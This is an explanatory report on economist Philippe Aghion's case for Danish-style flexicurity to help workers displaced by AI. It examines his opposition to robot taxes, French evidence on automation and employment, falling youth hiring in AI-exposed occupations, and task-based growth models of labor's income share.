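# Philippe Aghion on labor-market policy for AI-driven job displacement

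## Aghion's proposal and how the Danish system works

Philippe Aghion is a French economist who teaches at the Collège de France, INSEAD and the London School of Economics. He shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics with his co-author Peter Howitt and the economic historian Joel Mokyr. Aghion and Howitt won half the prize for their theory of growth through creative destruction, in which innovations make older products, firms and jobs obsolete. Aghion now applies that theory to artificial intelligence. He expects AI to raise productivity and, on balance, employment, but he expects some people to lose their jobs. To help them, he proposes flexicurity, the Danish combination of easy hiring and firing, generous unemployment benefits, and state help with retraining and job search.

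Aghion (2025), in *Job maker or job taker*, an article for the Spanish business school IESE, called himself "fond of the Danish system", in which the state retrains people who lose a job and helps them find another. He tied it to schooling, since well-educated people adapt more easily, and he rejected a tax on robots because he thinks it would discourage hiring. The article also summarizes the report of the French government's AI commission, which Aghion co-chaired with Anne Bouverot, but he introduces the Danish system with the word "personally", so it is safer to read the endorsement as his own than as the commission's.

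Aghion still favored this approach a year later. At an investment forum held by the asset manager Amundi on June 12, 2026, he described a system that gives firms a lot of flexibility, while the state retrains workers who lose their jobs, pays them "a very high unemployment subsidy" and directs them toward new work. Lin (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Aghion steps into the ring*, also reports that he thinks AI makes such a system more necessary than before. In Brussels on November 16, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026), he urged the European Union to strengthen protections for workers facing technological disruption, ease its limits on state aid and encourage new entrants in the AI market. BriefTea's *Nobel economist Aghion says AI can grow Europe's economy*, a short digest of the Euronews report, adds that he praised Denmark's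 combination of flexible employment and strong support for the unemployed.

Aghion has said less about who would pay. At the Amundi forum, he conceded that investing in people is costly and that France already has a lot of public debt. Lin reports that he proposed that governments keep public spending growth below GDP growth and, in return, use the euro area's joint borrowing capacity for education, research, AI and defense. These uses did not include unemployment benefits. El Deber's *Nobel de Economía defiende que la IA destruirá empleos* (2026), a Bolivian newspaper's copy of a Spanish wire story, reports that four days later in Barcelona he proposed that billionaires set up foundations to help finance education and unemployment systems, or else pay the highest possible taxes.

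### Why job loss comes with growth

The theory behind the proposal comes from a model that Aghion and Howitt published in 1992. In the model, the firm that makes the best version of a product earns extra profit, which economists call a rent. Rivals spend money on research in the hope of taking its place. When one succeeds, its product drives out the old one, and it earns the rent until another firm overtakes it. *Philippe Aghion* (Rey, 2026), a Belgian media executive's notes on a talk by Aghion, attributes growth to this succession of innovations.

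The rent pays for the research, so a government that abolished it would stop the process. But a successful innovator also has an incentive to use that money to keep the next one out, which is why Aghion rarely recommends flexicurity without also recommending tougher competition policy. He ended a lecture at the LSE with a package of competition, education and flexicurity.

When a new product replaces an old one, output rises, but the people who made and sold the old product lose their jobs. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) calls this process, creative destruction, a necessary consequence of successful growth and innovation. If that is right, a country cannot have the growth without the layoffs, and can only decide what happens to the people laid off.

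The 1992 model doesn't address the time workers spend between jobs, because it contains no unemployment. Its workers move straight from one use to the next at whatever wage clears the market. Aghion proposes flexicurity for real workers, such as bookkeepers, who don't move so smoothly. He thinks there will be new jobs for them. He told the Amundi audience that many new ideas are combinations of old ones and that AI can recombine old ideas much faster, so "new ideas are new jobs".

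Governments have alternatives to flexicurity. A robot tax applies to buying or using machines or software that replace workers. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no duty to seek work. Job protection laws make dismissal slow, expensive or impossible so that workers stay in their old jobs. Flexicurity leaves firms free to automate and dismiss workers, and pays only people who are out of work, on condition that they look for another job.

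### From dismissal to the next job

Suppose a Danish firm installs software that does most of its bookkeeping and decides it no longer needs one of its bookkeepers. (Aghion (2024), in *The Growth and Employment Effects of AI*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, put accountants among the most vulnerable occupations.) The firm can lay the bookkeeper off because Danish firms, in Aghion's phrase, "are free to hire and lay off". It must give notice, and the length depends on the contract, the collective agreement and, for salaried staff, years of service.

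Unemployment insurance in Denmark is voluntary. Workers get it by joining an insurance fund, which the state subsidizes. Those who never joined have no claim to the benefit if they lose their jobs and have to rely on social assistance. Aghion leaves this out of his short descriptions, so his statement that you receive a high subsidy whenever you lose your job applies only to insured workers.

An insured bookkeeper can receive up to 90% of their previous wage for up to two years, capped at 22,041 Danish kroner a month, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. In exchange, the bookkeeper has to search actively, accept appropriate work and take part in the training and job-search programs that the authorities assign. Economists call public spending on such programs active labor-market policy, to distinguish it from spending on benefits alone. Denmark spends more on it than any other country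 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The programs and the requirement to attend them get the least attention in speeches, but they may matter most. Danish experience suggests that easy firing and generous benefits do not produce good results without them.

In Aghion's 2024 account, the state proposes jobs to the unemployed worker and cuts the benefit if the worker refuses more than two that match his or her qualifications. *Labour flexibility beats unemployment*, a post from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, describes a stricter rule, under which job seekers face sanctions for refusing a job offer. Neither is a legal text, and Aghion's "two jobs" is probably best read as an illustration of the principle that benefits are conditional. The qualification clause still matters for the bookkeeper, because if AI has reduced bookkeeping jobs everywhere, the state will have few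 suitable jobs to offer, and the threat of a cut will have little effect until retraining qualifies the bookkeeper for other work.

The benefit stops after two years, though the Danish think tank CEPOS notes that it had no time limit in the 1990s. Defenders of generous benefits say that if Denmark cuts them, workers will demand longer notice periods in compensation and the bargain will collapse. CEPOS disagrees, pointing out that employment protection has not grown even though the benefit period has shrunk to two years. That is a fair point about the cuts so far, but it does not show how much further Denmark could cut the benefit before workers wanted their job security back.

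### How much of the wage the benefit replaces

Only low earners receive the full 90% of their previous wage, because the benefit is capped at 22,041 kroner a month. The cap takes effect at a monthly wage of 24,490 kroner (22,041 divided by 0.9). Above that wage the benefit stays the same, so the replacement rate, which is the benefit as a share of the previous wage, falls as the wage rises.

The wages in the table are round figures chosen for illustration, apart from the crossover wage, and are not Danish statistics. The calculation ignores tax and any supplements.

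| Monthly wage (kroner) | 90% of wage | Benefit paid | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 (low) | 19,800 | 19,800 | 90% |
| 24,490 (crossover) | 22,041 | 22,041 | 90% |
| 35,000 | 31,500 | 22,041 | 63% |
| 45,000 (stand-in for an average salary) | 40,500 | 22,041 | 49% |
| 60,000 | 54,000 | 22,041 | 37% |

A displaced worker who earned 22,000 kroner a month loses a tenth of that pay, and one who earned 45,000 loses about half. In a December 2025 opinion piece for Project Syndicate, Aghion wrote that under the Danish model the state "covers displaced workers' salaries" during retraining. This is nearly true for the lower-paid worker but a considerable exaggeration for the higher-paid one.

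The gap matters more for AI than it did for older kinds of automation. The occupations Aghion lists as exposed are office jobs, and some pay well above the crossover wage. Accountants and telephone salespeople are both on his list, but the Danish benefit would cushion an accountant with a mortgage much less than it would a low-paid salesperson. To deliver what the Project Syndicate piece promises, a government would have to raise the ceiling and pay for it. Still, the ceiling does not seem to have made Danes afraid of new technology. Howitt told NDTV that various studies find Danish workers fear it less than workers elsewhere do, and he recommends the model to every country.

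Some countries may not be able to afford the Danish system. The economist Abhirup Sarkar told NDTV that India already has the flexibility, since most of its workers are in informal jobs with no security, but may lack the tax revenue for the rest. Denmark's finances are also vulnerable. According to IZA World of Labor, a German institute's series of research summaries, the financial viability of flexicurity depends critically on a high employment rate. The system works as insurance, with most people working and paying taxes while a minority temporarily draws benefits. If AI put many people out of work at once and kept them out, costs would rise as the tax base shrank.

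### From the 2021 book to late 2026

Before ChatGPT existed, Aghion was already recommending flexicurity as a way to repair capitalism in general. *The Power of Creative Destruction*, which he wrote with Céline Antonin and Simon Bunel, appeared in French in 2020 and in English in 2021. The slides of his Nobel lecture, Aghion (2025), cite the book for a comparison in which the United States does poorly on inequality and social protection and Europe does poorly on innovation. They give the poverty rate as 17.8% in the United States and 5.8% in Denmark. Aghion argues in the slides that innovation and protection are complementary ("No trade off, rather, complementarity!!"), contrary to the usual view that a country has to choose between them. He lists flexicurity first among the policies that would combine the two.

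By April 2024 Aghion was applying the proposal to AI. He had just handed the French commission's report to President Macron, and in San Francisco he estimated that about 20% of jobs were at real risk of replacement. Those workers would need retraining for other jobs, and he thought a good school system and a Danish-style labor market could make that possible. "I think it can be done," he said, citing Germans who work in one career until 50 and then become travel guides. He did not expect mass unemployment, and in the July 2025 IESE article he still dismissed predictions of it as "fearmongering".

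Aghion's tone shifted in 2026. That spring, at a Paris engineering school, he said flatly that AI would destroy jobs as well as create them. Mines Paris – PSL's *AI, a “runaway horse” to be tamed to transform the economy* (2026) interpreted the talk as meaning that the speed of change matters more than the final number of jobs. In Barcelona on June 16, in remarks that El Deber carried in Spanish, Aghion himself said the problem is that jobs may be destroyed before new ones start to be created. He was not retracting his earlier research. Ara (2026), a Catalan newspaper, reported from the same event that he denied automation had destroyed jobs. He also maintained that the evidence so far showed no general harm from AI.

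Aghion also made a political argument at about the same time. WBJ's *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion* (2026), an English summary of a Polish press report from May, reports his warning that without proper support, the frustration of people who lose out could feed populism and slow progress. WBJ put "social rebellion" in the headline, which goes further than the summary. In San Francisco, he had defended flexicurity mainly for its benefits to people who lose their jobs, including to their health. In the newer argument, it also protects innovators, because voters who feel abandoned may turn against the technology.

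Aghion remains hopeful about AI's effect on growth. At a conference in Shanghai in September 2026, he estimated that AI could add about 1.08 percentage points to annual productivity growth over ten years, according to 紫牛新闻's *诺奖得主阿吉翁外滩演讲* (2026), a Chinese news report. He again cited the Danish system as a model, and added that societies need more than ever to raise the value of manual work and soft skills. Retraining could then lead to jobs outside the technology sector as well as within it.

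Aghion's remedy has stayed almost the same for five years, while the problem it has to solve has changed. If AI destroys jobs before it creates new ones, the length of the gap matters, because the Danish benefit lasts two years. Aghion told the San Francisco audience that in earlier technological revolutions, growth barely changed for about ten years after the first big discovery. A lag in growth is different from a lag in hiring, and by his count AI's ten years were already up in 2024. But he has not said how long he expects displaced workers to wait for new jobs, or what should happen to those still waiting when the benefit runs out.

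## Why Aghion opposes taxing robots

Aghion opposes a robot tax, even though it might slow layoffs and raise money for retraining. He thinks firms that automate usually end up employing more people, based on his research into French manufacturing with Céline Antonin, Simon Bunel and Xavier Jaravel. The research supports this view best for factories that compete with foreign ones, and much less well for businesses with local competitors.

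### How a firm can automate and still hire

When a machine takes over a task, the firm needs less labor to make each unit of its product. Economists call this fall in demand for labor the displacement effect. But each unit now costs less to make, and if the firm lowers its price, it can sell more at home and abroad. It then needs more people for the tasks the machine does not do. Economists call this rise in demand for labor the productivity effect. The firm hires if the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect.

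The outcome depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. If a hypothetical firm's new machine reduces labor per unit by 20% and lets the firm cut its price by 15%, employment becomes 0.80 × 0.85^(−ε) times what it was before, where ε is the elasticity. The 0.80 is the displacement effect, and 0.85^(−ε) is the growth in sales.

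| Elasticity of demand | Change in units sold | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +8% | −13% |
| 1 | +18% | −6% |
| 1.37 (break-even) | +25% | 0 |
| 2 | +38% | +11% |
| 4 | +92% | +53% |

The firm cuts jobs if the elasticity is below about 1.4 and adds them if it is above.

The 15% price cut is a generous assumption. If wages make up 30% of the firm's costs, saving a fifth of its labor lowers its unit cost by only 6%, before paying for the machine. Unless the machine also saves materials or improves the product, the break-even elasticity rises to about 3.6. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines that are just good enough to replace workers but barely lower costs "so-so technologies". These machines produce nearly all of the displacement effect but little of the productivity effect.

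### What happened in French factories

In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020) used administrative records on French manufacturers to test which effect was larger. In the first version, which covered 1994 to 2015, a firm with 10% more machinery had about 2% more jobs immediately and 4% more after ten years, an elasticity of employment to automation of 0.2 to 0.4. Later versions, which cover 1995 to 2017, give almost the same figures.

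The economists compared firms that made unusually large investments in machinery, in the top tenth of all changes, with other firms in the same narrow industry. Employment in the two groups had followed similar trends before the investment. Afterwards, it rose at the investing firms relative to the others, even among unskilled industrial workers. The investing firms' sales also rose, and after four years their export prices were about 10% lower, as the productivity effect requires.

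But a firm might buy machines because its orders are already rising, and then the orders would explain both the machines and the hiring. To deal with this, the economists studied firms that import their machines. These firms rarely change suppliers, and those that imported for 15 years kept the same main supplier for about 13 of those years. So when German machine makers improve, French firms that already buy from Germany get a better deal than those that buy from Italy, regardless of their own orders. Firms whose suppliers improved bought more machinery and employed more people, with an elasticity of 0.37.

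These gains are relative to other firms. Between the mid-1990s and 2017, low-skill employment fell by about 33% at firms that had invested more in automation at the start of the period and by about 45% at those that had invested less. These figures cover only firms that stayed open throughout.

The estimated elasticity was 0.93 for whole industries, counting firms that opened and closed. But in the latest version of the study, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand and Product Market Dynamics*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) found that industries gained jobs only where they faced import competition, a difference that matters a great deal for the tax argument. In the 2022 draft, the elasticity was 0.40 in industries with above-median import competition and 0.17 in the others, too small to distinguish from zero.

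The economists attribute the difference to business stealing, in which an automating firm takes customers from its rivals and the rivals cut jobs. If the rivals are abroad, France gains jobs and another country loses them, but if the rivals are French, the gains and losses partly cancel out within France. Customers switch easily between French and foreign versions of the same product, with an elasticity of about 6 implied by the study's results. They switch much less between the products of different industries, where the elasticity is close to 1. In the invented example, an elasticity of 6 is far above the break-even point and an elasticity of 1 is below it.

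The comparison between the two groups of industries is the weakest part of the study. For this step, the economists simply measured how machinery and jobs changed together between 1996 and 2017, instead of using their method based on foreign suppliers. The gap between the two estimates is 0.23, with a standard error of roughly 0.14 if the groups are independent, so it could be due to chance. The explanation makes sense, but the evidence that sheltered industries gain less is only suggestive.

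### Ten jobs lost per robot

Firm-level studies cannot show whether a whole country gains jobs. Suppose an automating firm adds ten workers and its rivals lay off ten. Comparing them shows a large advantage for automation, yet the country has as many jobs as before. The French economists did find that when a firm automated, its domestic competitors lost employment. In their survey *The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022) cite a similar result from Spain, where firms that adopted robots created jobs while other firms lost them.

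Comparing local areas captures some of these losses, because an area's total includes the rivals located there. In *Artificial Intelligence, Growth and Employment*, Aghion, Antonin and Bunel (2019) compared 297 French employment zones and got a much more negative result. They found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.686 percentage points. Since about 64% of the population had jobs, this means 10.7 jobs lost per robot (0.00686 × 1,000 / 0.64). France added about 20,000 robots between 1994 and 2014, which implies a loss of 214,000 jobs. The least educated workers suffered most, and the effect on college graduates was not significant.

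The economists had no count of the robots in each area, so they took the number each industry used nationally and assigned these robots to areas according to the industries people worked in. An area with many car workers therefore counts as an area with many robots. The car, rubber and food industries had 74% of all French robots by 2014. If car towns were losing jobs for other reasons, such as imports or the general decline of manufacturing, those losses would also appear as an effect of robots.

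Economists try to remove such influences by adding controls, in effect comparing areas that are alike in other respects. The 2019 estimate was a drop of 1.3 percentage points with no controls and about half that with the full set. In the 2022 survey, Aghion and colleagues reran the analysis and found that controlling for an area's share of manufacturing jobs was enough to shrink the estimate substantially and make it statistically insignificant. Several other combinations of controls still gave significant losses. The figure of ten jobs lost per robot is therefore unreliable, but the re-analysis does not show that robots were harmless.

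A later study by the same team, *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite. It used a broader measure that includes many kinds of factory machinery, and areas that invested more had higher employment and wages. The two findings may be compatible, because industrial robots are built to replace human work, while the broader measure also includes machines that help people do their jobs. If so, Aghion's research gives stronger grounds for opposing a tax on machinery in general than for opposing one on robots.

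Research on other countries is just as divided. The survey lists studies that found job losses from robots in the United States, no overall effect on employment in Germany and a positive association between robots and employment across fourteen European countries. Even these studies do not settle how robots affect total national employment, because comparing areas shows only which ones did better, and a robot in one town can change employment in all the others through prices and trade.

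### A tax in one country

Aghion and his co-authors think that curbing automation in one country "may be self-defeating because of foreign competition". Suppose France taxes robots and Germany does not. A French manufacturer puts off automating and keeps its price the same, while its German competitor automates, lowers its price and takes some of the French firm's customers. The French firm's sales fall, and it has to lay off workers whose jobs the tax was supposed to protect.

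The argument depends on trade with countries that don't have the same tax. If every large manufacturing country taxed robots equally, no foreign rival would gain an advantage. Prices would still be higher and output lower, but the effect on jobs would depend on how automation changes total employment across all countries, which Aghion and his colleagues leave to future research. Some of the French gains they measured came at the expense of workers elsewhere, and they acknowledge that this gives countries a reason to coordinate innovation policy.

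A worldwide robot tax seems unlikely, so Aghion can reasonably assume that a country taxing robots would be acting alone. But his public statements are broader than his research. In the IESE article, he opposed taxing robots without mentioning trade, other countries' taxes or the jobs lost at rival firms.

He and his co-authors also doubt that a tax is the right way to help those who lose out. They suggest that training aimed at particular groups, such as older workers who specialize in routine tasks, may work better than taxing robots or capital, a view consistent with his support for flexicurity.

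### Economists who would tax robots a little

Other economists favor a small tax on robots because of inequality rather than the number of jobs. Ideally, a government would compensate the workers whose wages robots push down. But it sees only people's incomes, so it cannot tell exactly who those workers are, and high income taxes discourage work. A tax on robots can narrow the wage gap before any redistribution.

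Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, worked out how large a robot tax should be. Their answer was 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022) in *Should we tax robots?*, an MIT news article about their work. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". He and Costinot would tax only the use of robots, since taxing the people who develop them would impede innovation. They also think the best rate may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then adds less to inequality.

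Aghion's warning about foreign competition has less force against a tax this small. The French results allow a rough estimate of its effect on jobs. If a tax reduced a firm's machinery by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, an elasticity of 0.37 implies that the firm's employment would fall by just under 2%. Whether less inequality would justify that loss is partly a political judgment. The case for the tax also has a weakness, because Costinot and Werning drew on Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how robots changed American wages. Those estimates come from comparing local areas, a method whose results in France were very sensitive to the choice of controls. If they exaggerate the harm, the right tax is even lower.

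Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) argue for a temporary robot tax in *Should Robots be Taxed?*. In their model of the US economy, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. People choose one kind of work before they start their careers and can never switch. Today's older routine workers chose before robots became cheap, so a government can help them without encouraging anyone else to choose routine work. But generous support for routine workers would give young people, who can still choose, less reason to learn other skills. The best robot tax in the model is therefore 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero once today's workers have retired.

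The model contains no foreign competitors, so it doesn't address Aghion's objection. Guerreiro and colleagues also differ from Aghion on retraining. He proposes moving displaced workers into new occupations, whereas they assume that nobody changes occupation after starting work. Much of their case for the tax depends on this assumption. Evidence that most 50-year-old workers, such as machine operators, cannot retrain would strengthen the case for a temporary tax and weaken the case for Aghion's plan.

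The paper also acknowledges a practical difficulty with its model. The government has to promise now that it will abolish the tax later, but in every later decade it would do better, by its own standards, to break the promise and help the routine workers of the time. On another point, the paper agrees with Aghion. Automation raises total output and tax revenue in the model, so there is no shortfall to fill with the robot tax that Bill Gates has proposed to replace revenue lost when routine jobs disappear.

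Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, told Bloomberg's Enda Curran in a 2026 interview that the tax code is "a bit too favorable to machines relative to people". Suppose a worker costs an employer $54,000 a year, made up of $45,000 in wages and $9,000 in payroll tax, while a machine that does the same work costs $50,000. The firm saves $4,000 by automating, but without the payroll tax the worker would be cheaper. Because the saving comes from the tax system and the firm is no more productive, automation of this kind does not bring the benefits that Aghion expects.

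A government can correct the imbalance by taxing machines more or by taxing labor less. Johnson recommends lowering payroll tax. Aghion's objection does not apply to that, because it cuts firms' costs instead of raising them. But it also reduces revenue, and the government still has to pay for generous unemployment benefits and retraining. Johnson's point weakens any general claim that leaving robots untaxed is neutral, because if the tax system already rewards firms for replacing people, some of the automation that Aghion wants to protect would not happen without that reward.

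### From factories to local services

Much of the work that AI may take over is in services, many of which customers buy locally. Johnson's example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company he said has about 20% of the San Francisco market. Uber and Lyft hurt taxi drivers but created work for other drivers, whereas Waymo automates most of the driving and leaves people a few odd jobs, such as closing a stuck taxi door for $20.

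Waymo takes rides from drivers in the same city. If San Francisco taxed driverless taxis, passengers would not switch to drivers in another country, so the argument about foreign rivals does not apply. The tax would raise fares and deprive people of a service they like, which may be reason enough to reject it. But unlike a French tax on factory robots, it could protect local driving jobs.

Automation can also increase employment in a local service. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, yet demand for tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened many more of them, each of which still needed tellers. Growing sales are less likely to make up for the lost work when machines do more of the job. A driverless taxi doesn't need a driver, however many people ride in it. In another invented example, if automation cut the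 labor in each ride by 95% and halved the fare, the number of rides would have to grow twentyfold to keep employment where it was, which would take a demand elasticity of about 4.3.

For services that are easy to trade, Aghion's argument may be stronger than it is for manufacturing. A Danish company can buy bookkeeping from a firm in another country, and software is easier to move across borders than machine tools. If Denmark alone taxed AI bookkeeping, some of the work would probably go abroad, and the bookkeepers who did it would lose their jobs anyway.

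The French study does not show how often this would happen. Its main measure of machinery excludes office and computer equipment, so it did not test software that does office work. Aghion says an ongoing study of Danish firms finds the same positive effect for AI, but in the same article he concedes that AI may not increase employment for administrative assistants and legal secretaries.

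## Whether AI leaves jobs to move to, and the basic income alternative

Flexicurity moves people from one job to another, so it works only if employers are hiring. Aghion expects firms that adopt AI to do much of that hiring, as he found with firms that adopted factory machinery, and he has tested this on French firms. But his data predate generative AI. Since generative AI arrived, hiring of young people has fallen sharply in the jobs most exposed to it.

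### French firms that adopted AI early

Aghion's first results, presented in 2024, came from a survey in which France's national statistical institute asked 9,000 firms about AI in 2019 and 2021. He and his colleagues compared 321 firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with almost 900 similar firms that did not. Employment rose at the adopters relative to the others, but not clearly in administrative and sales jobs, such as executive secretary.

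In their published study, *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (2025), Aghion, Bunel and colleagues kept only firms that had not adopted AI by 2017. That left 232 later adopters and 636 non-adopters, which they followed from 2014 to 2022. After adoption, adopters' employment and sales were each about 5% higher than those of non-adopters. This time, employment also grew in the occupations that earlier research had classed as easiest to replace, including accounting, secretarial work and telemarketing. According to the online appendix, adopters' mix of jobs stayed the same, so these occupations grew roughly in line with the rest of the firm.

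Replaceable jobs grew where firms used AI in production or computer security, and shrank slightly where they used it for administration. The average result is therefore more encouraging than the result for administrative uses such as bookkeeping.

The adopters had 108 employees on average, against 35 at the non-adopters, and three times the share of engineers. The economists compared each firm with its own past and with others in its industry. This removes the effect of permanent differences between firms, but rising orders could still explain both the purchase and the hiring, as with factory machinery. The economists acknowledge this, but note that in the machinery research this simple method gave similar results to the one based on foreign suppliers.

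The 5% also leaves out jobs lost at rival firms. In the opinion piece *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel accept that workers may lose their jobs to people at other firms that use AI, and consider this the main risk. This kind of job loss is fairly hopeful for flexicurity, because the growing firm may hire workers the shrinking firm dismissed. However, all these results concern what the economists call "first-generation AI", so they cannot show whether a firm that adopts a modern language model also hires.

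### Five percent of jobs or twenty

Aghion estimates that 20% of jobs are at risk, but INSEAD Knowledge, published by one of his universities, gives a figure below 5% in *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, its account of the French commission's report.

Aghion took the 20% figure from a chart. He and his colleagues scored 222 occupations listed by the French labor ministry on their exposure to AI and on how many of their tasks would be hard for AI to take over. He then ranked the occupations from most to least replaceable and added up their shares of employment. Accountants and telesales staff came first, followed by secretaries, and the risk was much lower by the time the running total reached about 20%. The figure therefore depends on where one judges that the curve has flattened.

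The lower figure probably counts only jobs that AI could replace outright. The economist Antonin Bergeaud, who adapted the exposure scores for France, estimated that these make up 5% of jobs and that automation could affect 10% to 20% of workers, according to *Generative AI and jobs*, a notice from POID, an LSE research program. Both figures seem to come from his work, and if so, they are compatible but describe different degrees of harm.

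Neither is a forecast of layoffs. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) reports a complaint from a Brussels workshop that people often treat exposure to AI as a measure of the risk of losing a job. The same caution applies to a newer count by economists at the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France, the French central bank. They found about 4.5 million French employees in the most exposed jobs, with accounting, administrative and secretarial staff at the top, according to *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026). Nearly 63% of the 4.5 million are women, compared with 49.5% of all employees.

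For a country planning a Danish-style system, the speed of job losses matters as much as the total number. If 20% of workers lost their jobs over ten years, or 2% a year, and each drew benefits for the full two years before finding another job, about 4% of the workforce would be drawing benefits because of AI at any one time. A rich country could probably afford that. If the same losses came within three years, the share would rise to about 13%.

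### Fewer openings for young people

The first clear changes since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 are in hiring. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) used administrative records of French workers starting and leaving permanent jobs between January 2019 and March 2026. Two of the study's five authors have also written with Aghion. To sort occupations by exposure to AI, the team had a language model rate whether AI could do each task in the public employment service's job database, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact the task requires.

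By March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. Departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least, so the drop in hires does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

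So Aghion can still maintain that AI has not reduced employment overall. But flexicurity depends on turnover. When people stay in their jobs and firms do not replace those who leave, displaced workers find fewer vacancies, even if total employment is steady. Flexicurity also helps newcomers less than people with a work history, because a graduate who can't find a first job has no previous wage for a benefit to replace, although Denmark does pay insured graduates a lower rate.

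The American evidence is similar. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month using records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in the July 2025 data. It comes mostly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

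Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. This fits Aghion's view that AI does not cause mass unemployment, but not his hope that the gains would be widely shared.

It remains uncertain how much of the American gap is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured cause and effect. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) also reports that young people find it harder to get AI-exposed jobs while employment among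 older workers is rising. However, researchers there attribute the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

In Denmark itself, the effects have been hard to find. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They reported in 2025 that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Goodger and Wierzbicka also say that aggregate data do not yet reflect immediate job displacement, citing a 2026 working paper from Denmark's central bank that uses monthly administrative records. Humlum and Vestergaard's survey ended in 2024, before AI could do much of the work it does now, and a study of people who already have jobs can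 miss people who couldn't get hired.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor) call the net effect on employment uncertain and recommend helping affected workers change occupation. They see a slowdown in youth employment and a first round of redundancies, mainly in finance and IT, but add that some firms use AI as an excuse for layoffs that have other causes.

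### What is left for people when machines do most tasks

Hiring data describe the present. To ask whether work will remain as AI improves, economists need a model, and Aghion helped build one. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks, each done either by people or by machines. In their model, the split of national income between the owners of capital and workers is

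capital share / labor share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Here β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K is the amount of capital (machines and software), and L is the amount of labor. The parameter ρ describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is negative, which means this is hard to do. For example, a hospital with unlimited automated scans still needs surgeons.

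Capital's share rises as machines take over more tasks, because β/(1−β) grows, but it falls as capital accumulates, because K/L grows and ρ is negative. Machine-made output becomes so plentiful and cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on it and more on whatever still needs a person. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that services that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending as manufactured goods get cheaper.

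In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so β approaches 1 without reaching it. Capital's share of national income settles at about one third. Workers still earn the other two thirds while doing an ever-smaller fraction of the tasks, because those tasks are essential and only workers can do them.

That result requires a lot of capital. The next table uses the formula with ρ = −1. The second and third columns hold K/L at an arbitrary 100, and the last shows the K/L needed for labor to keep two thirds of income.

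| Tasks automated (β) | Labor's share of income | Wage (first row = 1) | K/L needed for labor to keep two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 86% | 4.7 | 32 |
| 90% | 55% | 7.8 | 162 |
| 95% | 22% | 4.8 | 722 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.3 | 19,602 |

As the share of tasks automated (β) rises from 50% to 90%, labor's share of income falls by almost half, but the wage rises nearly eightfold because total output grows even faster than labor's share shrinks. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also argues that wages can rise while labor's share falls. Past 90%, the wage collapses because all the workers crowd into the few remaining tasks, and there is too little capital in the automated tasks to make the workers' labor scarce and valuable. To keep labor's share at two thirds while β rises from 90% to 99%, capital per worker would have to grow 121-fold.

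Whether labor keeps its share therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Aghion and his co-authors note that if automation is fast enough, capital's share approaches 100% even though some tasks still need people. In the newer model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as they gather data, and capital's share approaches 100% under broader conditions. Automation spreads quickly enough to overcome Baumol's effect, even when tasks cannot easily replace one another.

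If machines can do every task, β equals 1 and there is no race. Output becomes A × K, where A is the level of technology. The equation no longer includes labor, so labor's share is zero. The step from automating almost all tasks to automating all of them therefore matters much more than any earlier step.

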